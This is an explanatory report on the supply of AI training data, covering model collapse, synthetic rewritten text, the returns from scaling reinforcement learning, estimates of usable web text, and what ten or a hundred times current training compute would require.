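In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. They found that indiscriminate use of generated text causes irreversible defects because the rarest kinds of content disappear, an effect they named model collapse. According to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, nearly all the language models they trained this way tended to repeat phrases.

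Random sampling alone can cause this loss. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each document a model writes has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. If the model writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. The successor then never learns about it, and neither does any later model in the series. A subject that appears in one document in 100 has only a 0.004% chance of being missing from those 1,000 documents.

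These experiments replaced human text with generated text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), researchers instead kept the human text and added each model's output to it, and the collapse no longer occurred. A simple case shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose each "model" only estimates the average of its training numbers, then generates the same quantity of new numbers around its estimate. If every generation sees only the latest numbers, it inherits all earlier errors and adds its own, so after k generations the variance of the error is k times as large as after the first. If it pools the new numbers with all the old ones, generation i contributes only 1/i of the pool. The variance after k generations is then

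1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²

times the original, which never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations, replacement has increased the variance 100-fold and accumulation by less than two thirds.

A drawback of accumulating data is that the pool keeps growing. By the time it is 100 times its original size, only 1% of it is human text. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an experiment in which each model trained on only a sample of the growing pool, and the error still levelled off. But it also cites Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that mixing in real data doesn't prevent collapse. In one of their experiments, 1% synthetic text in the training data was enough to harm a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories.

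The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse". In the averaging example, if 1% of the numbers come from a source that is off by 10, the estimate is off by 0.1 however many numbers there are. This error doesn't grow from one generation to the next, so in that sense nothing collapses. But more data of the same kind never removes it, which matters to anyone hoping for a tenfold gain from tenfold data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data, and the remedies it lists all involve keeping the old data or regularly adding real data.

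### Rewritten web pages

Unlike the collapse experiments, developers who rewrite web pages generate text only once and give the model a human document to start from. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training over 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, either as clear prose in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote new textbook chapters from keywords. Kang and colleagues mixed each kind of generated text with ordinary web pages and measured the trained models' loss on 15 collections of English text.

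| Synthetic text | Alone | Two thirds synthetic, one third web | One third synthetic, two thirds web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten as clear prose | No better than web text | Better | Better |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No better than web text | Better | Better |
| Textbook chapters | Much worse | Worse | Better, from about 20 billion tokens |

When the amount of data was large, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Kang and colleagues then searched more closely for the best share of rewritten pages and found that it settled at around 30%. This figure is only approximate because they tested no shares between 20% and 50% in this search. An earlier study by Maini and colleagues had recommended 50%.

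Synthetic text helped less as models grew. With 50 billion tokens of data, larger models did slightly worse when two-thirds of the data was rewritten text than when one-third was, and textbook chapters had less of an advantage over plain web text than they did for smaller models. Developers of the Phi models, which relied heavily on textbook-style data, have argued that such text improves reasoning when training is long and adding more web text helps little. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary English, so their results can't rule this out.

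The 5- to 10-fold saving is also measured against a weak baseline, unfiltered web text. Developers usually discard most low-quality pages before training. Kang and colleagues liken rewriting in clear prose to aggressive filtering, so filtering alone would probably achieve part of the gain.

The saving also depends on the target loss. Kang and colleagues estimate that the loss has a lower floor with the mixtures than with web text. As the target approaches the floor for web text, the amount of web text needed grows without limit, and so does the saving. A factor of 5 to 10 therefore applies only to a certain range of losses.

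Rewriting also takes computation. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations for each token it writes, and reading a source of the same length roughly doubles that. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 billion operations per token. If a third of the training text is rewritten, the average computation per token is about 2.6 times as high, still well below the 5- to 10-fold saving. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the same rewriting would add less than 2% to the computation used in training.

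According to fits to experiments with fresh text, 100 times the compute requires 6 to 12 times as much text. The saving would cover most of that text if it held for large models, but GPT-4's estimated training set is 65 times as large as the largest in this study. Kang and colleagues fitted their curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and predicted the losses at 200 billion to within 0.41% on average. This is good evidence that the curves hold when doubling the data, but much weaker evidence for their extrapolation to 8 trillion tokens. They also cite a study in which gains from rewritten text levelled off early when researchers used it to train a finished model further.

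### Whether rewriting adds information

A rewritten page can't contain facts about the world that were neither in its source nor in the text that trained the rewriting model. Information theory states this as an inequality. If W stands for the facts, S for the source page, T for the rewriting model's training text, and Y for the new page, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; S, T)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The rule holds if the rewriting model has no other access to the facts. It does allow a gain for a developer who doesn't have T. A small company that uses another company's model as the rewriter also gets some of that company's data, in compressed form. For a leading developer that already trains on nearly everything in T, there is little to import.

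The inequality also doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but a student learns them faster by reading them than by working them out. Similarly, a model with limited parameters and training time may learn more from a clear explanation than from a rambling one with the same content.

The experiments suggest that model-generated text helps mostly because it is easier to learn from. Kang and colleagues had models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model produced better training text than the smallest model, but the largest model's text was no better still, and its clear-prose versions were consistently worse. If the benefit came from knowledge that the rewriter added, the largest model should have helped most. This test used only 5 billion tokens and no more than 20% synthetic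 text, so it might have missed a benefit that appears in longer training. Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment supports the same conclusion, since the student improved even with a teacher of its own size and no new human text.

Sources outside the model can add information, however. If a model writes 1,000 programs and a computer runs them, the results show which ones work, and that information may not have been in any training text. Laboratory experiments and proof checkers can add information in the same way.

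### How reinforcement learning uses graded attempts

Reinforcement learning feeds such outside results back into training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version for mathematics:

1. The training program draws 48 problems from its collection.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution.
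3. A grader scores every attempt, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The program subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
5. It changes the model's parameters to make every token in the positive attempts more likely and every token in the negative ones less likely.
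6. The updated model attempts the next batch.

Mathematics and programming suit this loop because a program can grade the answers. A script extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, or runs the code against a set of tests. This takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and works even if the model finds a solution that no person would have thought of. No comparable script can grade a legal strategy or a short story.

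The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts get the same score, because every difference from the average is then zero. The chance of a mixed result is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. This is nearly 100% for p = 0.5 and 81% for p = 0.9, but only 15% for p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. As the model improves, problems therefore stop being useful once it solves them almost every time. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts, and this produced a better final model than keeping every problem.

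### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out how performance grows with reinforcement-learning compute. Most runs used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which they set aside for testing. The share of test attempts that were correct followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

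R₀ is the initial success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61 ± 0.02, so this model would never get much more than 61% of attempts right, however long it trained.

In one comparison, the best recipe had a B of about 2. With that value, the model goes from 10% to 90% of its total gain when compute increases by a factor of 81^(1/2), or 9. A further tenfold increase in compute can add at most the remaining 10%.

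The ceiling depends on the model, training method and set of problems, and some changes raise it. Calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer attempts, of up to 32,000 tokens, slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. That comparison leaves out pretraining, which was also larger for Scout, so it doesn't show that larger models need less compute overall.

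Other researchers fit a straight line to the success rate against the logarithm of compute, which means every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this line with a curve that levels off at a ceiling. It finds that both fit the measured part of a run almost perfectly, because most runs end long before the ceiling becomes visible. The straight line can't continue indefinitely, since it would pass 100%.

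Both curves gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable ones for code and planning tasks. Khatri and colleagues also usually extrapolated to twice the compute, from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours in their longest run. Their largest extrapolation, for Scout, was to 2.8 times the compute. A forecast for ten times the compute therefore goes well beyond what these experiments tested.

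### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argued that reinforcement learning improves models far less per unit of compute than pretraining or letting a finished model think longer. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on the AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition. When o1 used 100 times as much compute to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculated that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

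In a later chart of o1 and its successor o3, scores rise at a similar slope, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. By Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in this training helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens per answer. The differences between o1 and o3, and between o3 and GPT-5, fit this rule if each model had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before.

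To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord used the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, in which each new model used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the previous one. Two earlier estimates equate one such step with about 1,000 times the compute per answer. Reinforcement learning compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as compute per answer for the same gain, so it would have to grow by a factor of 1,000,000 to match one step.

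Companies could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra total compute because they started from almost nothing. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once the two stages use equal compute, as a chart from xAI suggested they did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected a further tenfold increase to bring one more jump in reasoning, after which gains would no longer come with little extra compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the revised preprint of November 2025, allows for "another jump or two" from a 10- or 100-fold increase.

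He had already proposed a reason for the poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, each token provides at most 16 bits of new information, and about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, a whole attempt provides at most one bit, which is whether it was right or wrong. Attempts of over 10,000 tokens therefore provide less than 0.0001 bits per token. The length limit in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, 14,336 tokens, is in the same range. Tasks that take a million tokens provide about a millionth of a bit per token.

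An attempt provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, it provides 0.47 bits on average, and at 99%, 0.08. Teaching a model to be highly reliable is therefore especially slow. Ord qualifies this argument by noting that graders can give partial credit, that a bit about success at a valuable task may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a forum comment, and that a model may not absorb all the information it gets.

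### Replies to Ord

In the comments on the forum version, *How well does RL scale?*, a commenter addressed as Jacob pointed out that low information per token can't by itself explain a shallow slope. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same gain, its curve would lie further to the right on a logarithmic scale but rise just as steeply. The slope is shallower only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on.

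Ord accepted this and suggested that longer attempts could be the cause. During the training of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, attempts grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute then grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, which alone would halve the slope. Jacob agreed with the calculation, but guessed that the overall disadvantage would be smaller than Ord's estimate as developers spent more on better problems.

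Ord's numbers imply that reinforcement learning needs the cube of the factor by which pretraining compute must grow, so a gain that takes 100 times as much compute in pretraining would take 1,000,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Jacob guessed a power of 1.5 to 2, which would make it 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. If total training compute keeps doubling twice a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes five years and a million-fold increase takes ten.

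Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also calls the evidence thin, because it rests on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts, and the axes had no numbers. The unnumbered axes are less of a problem than they seem, because Ord's revised preprint reproduces a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirms that they cover a factor of 100. A more serious objection is that OpenAI had little reason to make this training efficient while it was still a tiny part of the budget. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older method. If a new recipe doubled the slope in Ord's calculation, the factor for a GPT-sized step would fall from 1,000,000 to 1,000. But those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so it isn't known whether the improvement carries over.

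Another commenter objected that training and thinking time aren't interchangeable, because a model without reinforcement learning levels off earlier and can't match Grok 4 by writing 100 times as much. Epoch AI and Ord both agree that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible. Ord's main point is that users then have to pay for the longer answers every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given level of performance falls quickly.

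On balance, Ord's qualitative claim is well supported. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's score on one mathematics test by about 16 percentage points, half the gain from a tenfold increase in the compute used per answer. The million-fold figure is much less certain, because it comes from multiplying two rough exponents and depends on training methods staying the same.

### How many problems a model needs

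In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues tested how many times the same problems can be reused in training. They trained models with 500 million to 14 billion parameters on up to 50,000 mathematics problems. In one experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, they kept the total amount of training fixed but used fewer distinct problems and repeated them more often. Repeating each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference. At 100 repetitions, the model was clearly overfitting.

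This is far more repetition than is useful in ordinary pretraining, where text loses much of its value after about four passes. Repetition probably does less harm here because only the problem and its answer stay the same. The model writes new attempts every time, and their mistakes change as it improves. One step in the loop described by Khatri and colleagues produces up to 11 million tokens of attempts from 48 problems. Their longest run had 7,400 steps, which at 48 problems per step would be almost seven passes over the training problems. The run used larger batches, so it made more passes than that.

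More attempts per problem also help. Tan and colleagues compared 4, 8, 16 and 32 attempts at each problem, and for a given number of problems, 32 always gave the best results. A developer can therefore at least partly make up for a shortage of problems by using more compute. With little compute, though, fewer attempts at more problems worked better.

Tan and colleagues also fitted power laws for the share of test problems that a model got wrong. For the 14-billion-parameter base model, the error rate falls with the number of problems D as D^(−0.0739), so ten times as many problems reduce errors by 16%. For the smallest model, the reduction is under 2%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would take over 30 trillion times as many problems even for the largest model, so that gain would have to come from a better base model or a better method. Much of the 16% may be due to longer training, since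 more problems probably also meant more training, and repeated problems worked almost as well as new ones.

### Transfer to other kinds of tasks

Tan and colleagues found little sign that training a model on mathematics makes it better at other subjects. Their 14-billion-parameter model improved on four unseen mathematics tests, from school exercises to competition problems, but only marginally on programming and on graduate-level questions from many fields, and it got worse at logic puzzles. This suggests that a large set of mathematics problems would not be enough to improve a model at everything. Training on several subjects at once can work, as Khatri and colleagues found with mathematics and code, but it requires problems from each of them.

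Ord expected this narrowness. Pretraining text covers thousands of subjects that developers never specifically chose, so a model that improves on one test usually improves on many others. In reinforcement learning, developers choose every task. Ord points to DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He hypothesizes that models will keep gaining depth in the chosen areas and will surprise their developers with new abilities less often.

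All of the tests in this experiment, including the logic puzzles, have answers that a program can check, so the experiment doesn't show how well training in mathematics transfers to writing, advice or management. The poor transfer to neighbouring subjects gives little reason for optimism, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters and were trained in a single subject. Larger models with more varied training may generalise better.

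A developer could instead train on such tasks directly, with people or another model as graders, but the quality of the grading would limit how much the model can learn. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a grader that is wrong at random in one case out of five passes on at most 0.28 bits per attempt. The same information therefore takes at least 3.6 times as many attempts as with a grader that makes no errors. Systematic errors are worse because repetition doesn't average them out. If a grader prefers long answers, the model learns to write long answers, and more compute reinforces this instead of correcting it.

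### Ten times the data, counted in tasks

If a developer increases reinforcement-learning compute tenfold, the model generates ten times as many tokens in its attempts at problems, but these tokens come from the extra compute and are not a new supply of data. The number of extra problems the developer needs depends on how often each one can be reused and whether attempts get longer. Suppose the developer has 50,000 problems, has used each once, and can use each up to 25 times. If attempts lengthen in proportion to training steps, as with DeepSeek-R1, the number of uses grows only as the square root of compute.

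| Reinforcement-learning compute | Problems needed if attempts stay the same length | Problems needed if attempts lengthen |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 50,000 (no new ones) | 50,000 (no new ones) |
| 100x | 200,000 | 50,000 (no new ones) |
| 1,000,000x (Ord's estimate for one GPT-sized step) | 2 billion | 2 million |

These numbers are minimums because the calculation ignores problems that become too easy. A stronger model also needs harder problems, not only more problems of the same difficulty. A developer who has already used every problem 25 times has no reserve of further uses and needs new problems in proportion to the additional uses.

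"Ten times the data" can also mean ten times as many kinds of tasks. A set of 50,000 mathematics problems can grow to 500,000 with 450,000 more mathematics problems or with 50,000 problems in each of nine new fields. The new fields would probably do more for a model's general usefulness, because training transfers poorly between subjects. But each new field needs its own way to tell good work from bad, while one script can grade all the mathematics problems.

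## Estimates of how much data exists and what more would cost

Repeated, rewritten and graded training data all start from human writing. Epoch AI estimates the usable supply of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That is probably enough for a training run with ten times the compute of the largest one it had estimated by September 2025, which would need about 130 trillion tokens. A run with a hundred times the compute would need about 410 trillion, more than the central estimate. Cutting reducible loss to a tenth would take several times all the text on the web. Private messages, books and video could add to the supply, but privacy, copyright and doubts about their usefulness rule out much of it. Paying people to write new text costs far more per token.

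### Counting the text on the web

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text the web holds by multiplying the number of pages by the average amount of text per page, then converting the total to tokens. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the indexed web, the part that search engines can find. To estimate its size, they chose 100 words, measured the share of pages in a large web sample that contained each word, and looked up how many results Google reported for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in 1,000 and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

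An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, or roughly four English letters. The central values give

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, because the researchers combined the whole range of each number instead of only its middle.

| Stock of text | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
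|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, the public web archive | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

The Common Crawl figure comes from the same multiplication, using 75 billion distinct addresses. For the whole web, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that amount by the number of internet users in every other year, and added up the years. This assumes that the average user wrote as much in 2005 as in 2024, and it counts text that has since disappeared, so the result is best read as an upper bound.

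The estimate for the indexed web has weaknesses too. It may be too high, because Google's ordinary search page reports only about half as many results as the programming interface used for the estimate. It may instead be too low, because 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, compared with 20% of the whole web according to one survey. If Common Crawl and Google both underrepresent other languages to that extent, the true total could be 2.25 times as large. Either error would still leave the total inside the published interval.

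### From raw text to usable text

Much of the web is not useful for training. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment by Marion and colleagues, who got the best results by keeping only the top tenth of a Common Crawl sample. Adding the rest seemed to bring no benefit over repeating that tenth. Other developers had discarded less, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is usable.

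They then multiplied the remainder by 3 to 5 to account for training on the same data several times. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues would support a multiplier of up to 15, but reaching it would take many more passes over the data than developers normally make.

Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion tokens of distinct usable text, and training on it repeatedly makes it worth 300 to 500 trillion. A shorter account by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), also called *Will we run out of data?*, estimates the total at about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The full paper gives about 400 trillion, but that figure is for 2028, when the web will be larger. If the web grows 5% a year, the middle of the paper's range, 300 trillion becomes 365 trillion after four years. The remaining gap is small for an estimate this rough.

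Both totals already include repetition, so a developer who plans to train on the 300 trillion four times is counting the benefit of repetition twice.

### When models would use it all

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for training data in two ways. In the first, they assumed that training sets would keep growing about 2.4-fold a year, as they had since 2010, from the 10 trillion tokens typical of the largest sets in early 2024. In the second, they started from a forecast of training compute and assumed that developers use 20 tokens per parameter. With the two projections weighted equally, the median year in which a single training run would use the whole supply is 2028 (80% interval, 2026 to 2032).

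Faster growth in new writing would hardly delay the date when training data runs out. If the web grew by 20% a year for a decade instead of 10%, it would end up about 2.5 times as large as it would at the slower rate, but demand for data grows by nearly that factor in a single year.

An earlier version of the forecast is old enough to check. *Will we run out of ML data?*, published by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues in November 2022, predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text in 2024 and low-quality text between 2032 and 2040, depending on the projection. It estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from edited sources such as books and scientific papers.

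Demand grew about as expected. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire estimated supply. But training sets kept growing, because the estimate was too low. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could outperform edited collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They had also found that models could learn from the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. A better filter or training method could again push back the projected date when the data runs out.

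The forecasters did not assume that progress would end when the data ran out. In 2022, they gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. In 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that data shortages would halt progress at 10%.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) raised its estimate of training set growth to 2.7-fold a year. Its overview says public text could plausibly run out before 2027, while its chapter on data says before 2030. In April 2025, Meta reported training Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens. If training sets grew 2.7-fold a year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in spring 2027, between the two dates.

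Disclosed training sets have fallen short of that trend. It would have reached about 180 trillion tokens by October 2026, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V4 models on a little over 32 trillion, according to Kili Technology, a data-labelling company. That is more than twice the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek V3, but less than Llama 4 Scout used. Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 2025, used 36 trillion, and Trinity Large, an American open model, used 17 trillion. The companies with the strongest models rarely publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell whether their data growth has slowed too.

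By Epoch AI's estimates, the 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout are equivalent to about 40% of the distinct usable text on the indexed web. Elon Musk's claim that AI training has exhausted all human data, quoted in OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, therefore goes too far, at least for models whose training data size has been disclosed. OpenMined also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world has reached "peak data", which is easier to defend if it means that the supply will never again grow as fast as demand.

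### Ten and a hundred times the largest run

How many tokens a compute budget calls for follows from the formula for training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D = √(20C/6)

The largest training run with a published Epoch AI estimate as of September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table applies the formula to that run and to multiples of it. The last row instead uses the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, in which cutting reducible loss tenfold requires 540 times as much text.

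| | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Compared with a supply of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 0.14 times |
| Ten times the compute | 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 trillion | 0.43 times |
| 100 times the compute | 5 × 10²⁸ | 408 trillion | 1.4 times |
| Reducible loss ten times lower | 2 × 10³² | 22,000 trillion | 73 times |

Ten times the compute looks feasible. It would require 129 trillion tokens, so a developer with all the usable text on the indexed web, around 100 trillion tokens, would have to train on it only about 1.3 times. But if the supply is at the low end of its estimated interval, 129 trillion is too much.

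With 100 times the compute, a developer would have to train on all of that text more than four times. Villalobos and colleagues expect a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to use up the supply in 2028, so 100 times the compute of the largest 2025 run would almost exactly reach the limit. There would be just enough text if the supply were their 400 trillion tokens instead of the rounded 300 trillion.

A tenfold cut in reducible loss would take far more text than any such limit allows. It would take 22 quadrillion tokens (22,000 trillion), which is seven times the estimate for the whole web. Even under the fit by Qin and colleagues, which requires the least text, it would take about 8 quadrillion.

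The choice of fit matters less for smaller increases in compute. From a starting point of 41 trillion tokens, the three fits from the experiments with fresh text give 100 to 140 trillion tokens for ten times the compute and 250 to 500 trillion for 100 times.

The starting point may be too high, because part of the largest run was reinforcement learning, which needs little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1 used only tens of millions of tokens of human-written text, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. If reinforcement learning took half of the compute, as a chart from xAI suggested for Grok 4, the pretraining half would need 29 trillion tokens. Ten times as much pretraining compute would need 91 trillion tokens, and 100 times as much would need 290 trillion, just under the central estimate.

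### Why developers use more text than the formula says

The formula gives the best model for a training budget, but a company also has to pay to run the model. Halving the size of a dense model roughly halves that cost. Developers therefore often overtrain, which means they train a smaller model on more text.

Villalobos and colleagues define fivefold overtraining as using five times the best number of tokens per parameter. With the same compute, this makes the model smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and the training text larger by the same factor. The smaller model costs 55% less to run, and its reducible loss is only about 4% higher by the refitted Chinchilla formula. Overtraining 100-fold makes the model a tenth of the size but raises reducible loss by 35%.

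To estimate how far companies would overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that splits a fixed budget between training and running a model to maximise profit. Customers want more answers when the model is better or the price is lower. If demand responds only weakly to price, the developer stays close to 20 tokens per parameter. If it responds more strongly, overtraining fivefold or even 100-fold becomes profitable. The researchers expected the data to be fully used by 2027 with fivefold overtraining and by 2025 with 100-fold overtraining, both earlier than without it.

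Actual models vary just as widely. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold and the 8-billion-parameter version nearly 100-fold. Developers usually overtrain their largest models least because overtraining those models costs the most. Heavy overtraining is therefore a poor guide to how much text the largest training runs need.

### Sparse models

Many recent models are also sparse, meaning that each token passes through only a small part of the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a common design called a mixture of experts, in which some layers consist of many small networks, or "experts". A few experts process every token. The model scores how well each of the others suits the current token and uses only the best matches. In the first few layers, a fixed rule assigns experts by the token's identity instead.

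In the formula C = 6ND, N stands for active parameters, because only those count towards training compute. Kili Technology reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Its pretraining on 32 trillion tokens took about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model trained with the same compute would need only 5.6 trillion tokens.

Experiments from January 2025 suggest that much of this extra text is useful. The best number of tokens per active parameter was about three times as high as for dense models when one parameter in eight was active, and about six times as high when one in 32 was active, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A likely reason is that each expert sees only a fraction of the tokens, so training all of them well takes more text.

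The optimum for dense models may also be higher than 20. Meta found about 40 tokens per parameter best for its own data when it planned the largest Llama 3 model. Starting from 40 would put the best ratio for sparse models at 120 or 240 tokens per active parameter. Replacing the 20 in the formula with each of these ratios gives the following needs, in trillions of tokens:

| Type of training | Tokens per active parameter | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Ten times the compute | 100 times the compute |
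|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, compute-optimal | 20 | 41 | 129 | 408 |
| Dense, overtrained fivefold | 100 | 91 | 289 | 913 |
| Sparse, one parameter in 8 active | 120 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 |
| Sparse, one parameter in 32 active | 240 | 141 | 447 | 1,414 |
| Dense, overtrained 100-fold | 2,000 | 408 | 1,291 | 4,082 |

With the sparsest design in the table, training with ten times the compute takes more data than the central estimate of supply. With 100 times the compute, a developer would have to repeat all the usable text on the indexed web about 14 times, well beyond the range in which repeated text is nearly as good as new text.

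This argument depends on multiplying two ratios from different experiments and extending the product to much larger runs. If better filtering lowers the best ratio, as Bi and colleagues found for high-quality text, less text would be needed. A developer who is short of text can also build a less sparse model. That would give up some of the efficiency of sparse models, so a shortage of text would reduce the gain from ten times the compute but not prevent it.

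Developers who run out of new text could also undertrain, the opposite of overtraining, by enlarging the model without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could match the improvement from up to 100 times the compute with unlimited text, but would itself take 100 to 1,000 times the compute. They expected progress to continue this way for three to six years, slowing before it levelled off.

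### Private messages and social media

The largest untapped stocks of text are on platforms that search engines can't read. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, Twitter (now X) 17 trillion, and Instagram 8 trillion. They estimated the total for all such platforms by dividing each site's stock by its share of web traffic. This gives 3,000 trillion tokens based on Facebook but 140 trillion based on Reddit, so their average of 760 trillion is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

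Messaging services carry even more. In 2020, people sent about 100 billion messages a day through Meta's apps. Villalobos and colleagues counted 4.5 tokens per message, or 165 trillion tokens a year. But their source gives an average of 5.66 words per message, which is about 7 tokens at 0.8 words per token, so the total should be closer to 260 trillion. For email, they assumed that a tenth of messages are unique, at 50 words each, or roughly 625 trillion tokens a year.

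Few of these tokens are likely to end up in a training set. Villalobos and colleagues call the use of private data a grave violation of privacy and expect it to face legal challenges. Competing companies own the platforms, so no single developer could combine their data. Much of the text would also be poor training material, since short replies make little sense to a reader who doesn't know the people involved.

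Full access to social media and messages could raise the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues expected this to delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the text supports only four times the compute. At the recent growth rate, training compute quadruples in about a year.

### Books, publishers and company records

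Books are better training material, but there are too few. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare ways of splitting text into tokens, the average book had about 590,000 characters, or 140,000 tokens. At that length, going from 41 to 129 trillion tokens with books alone would take over 600 million books. The 2022 forecast implied a supply of only about 5 trillion tokens from edited sources of all kinds, including books and scientific papers.

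Copyright affects these sources more than the rest of the web. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that courts had not yet decided whether training on published text counts as "fair use", the American exception that allows some copying without permission. Individual bloggers would find it hard to prove that a company had used their work, and few could afford a lawsuit. Publishers can afford to sue, but they can also sell licences, and OpenAI had made agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. Epoch AI concluded that copyright was unlikely to reduce the volume of text much but could prevent developers from using some of the best text.

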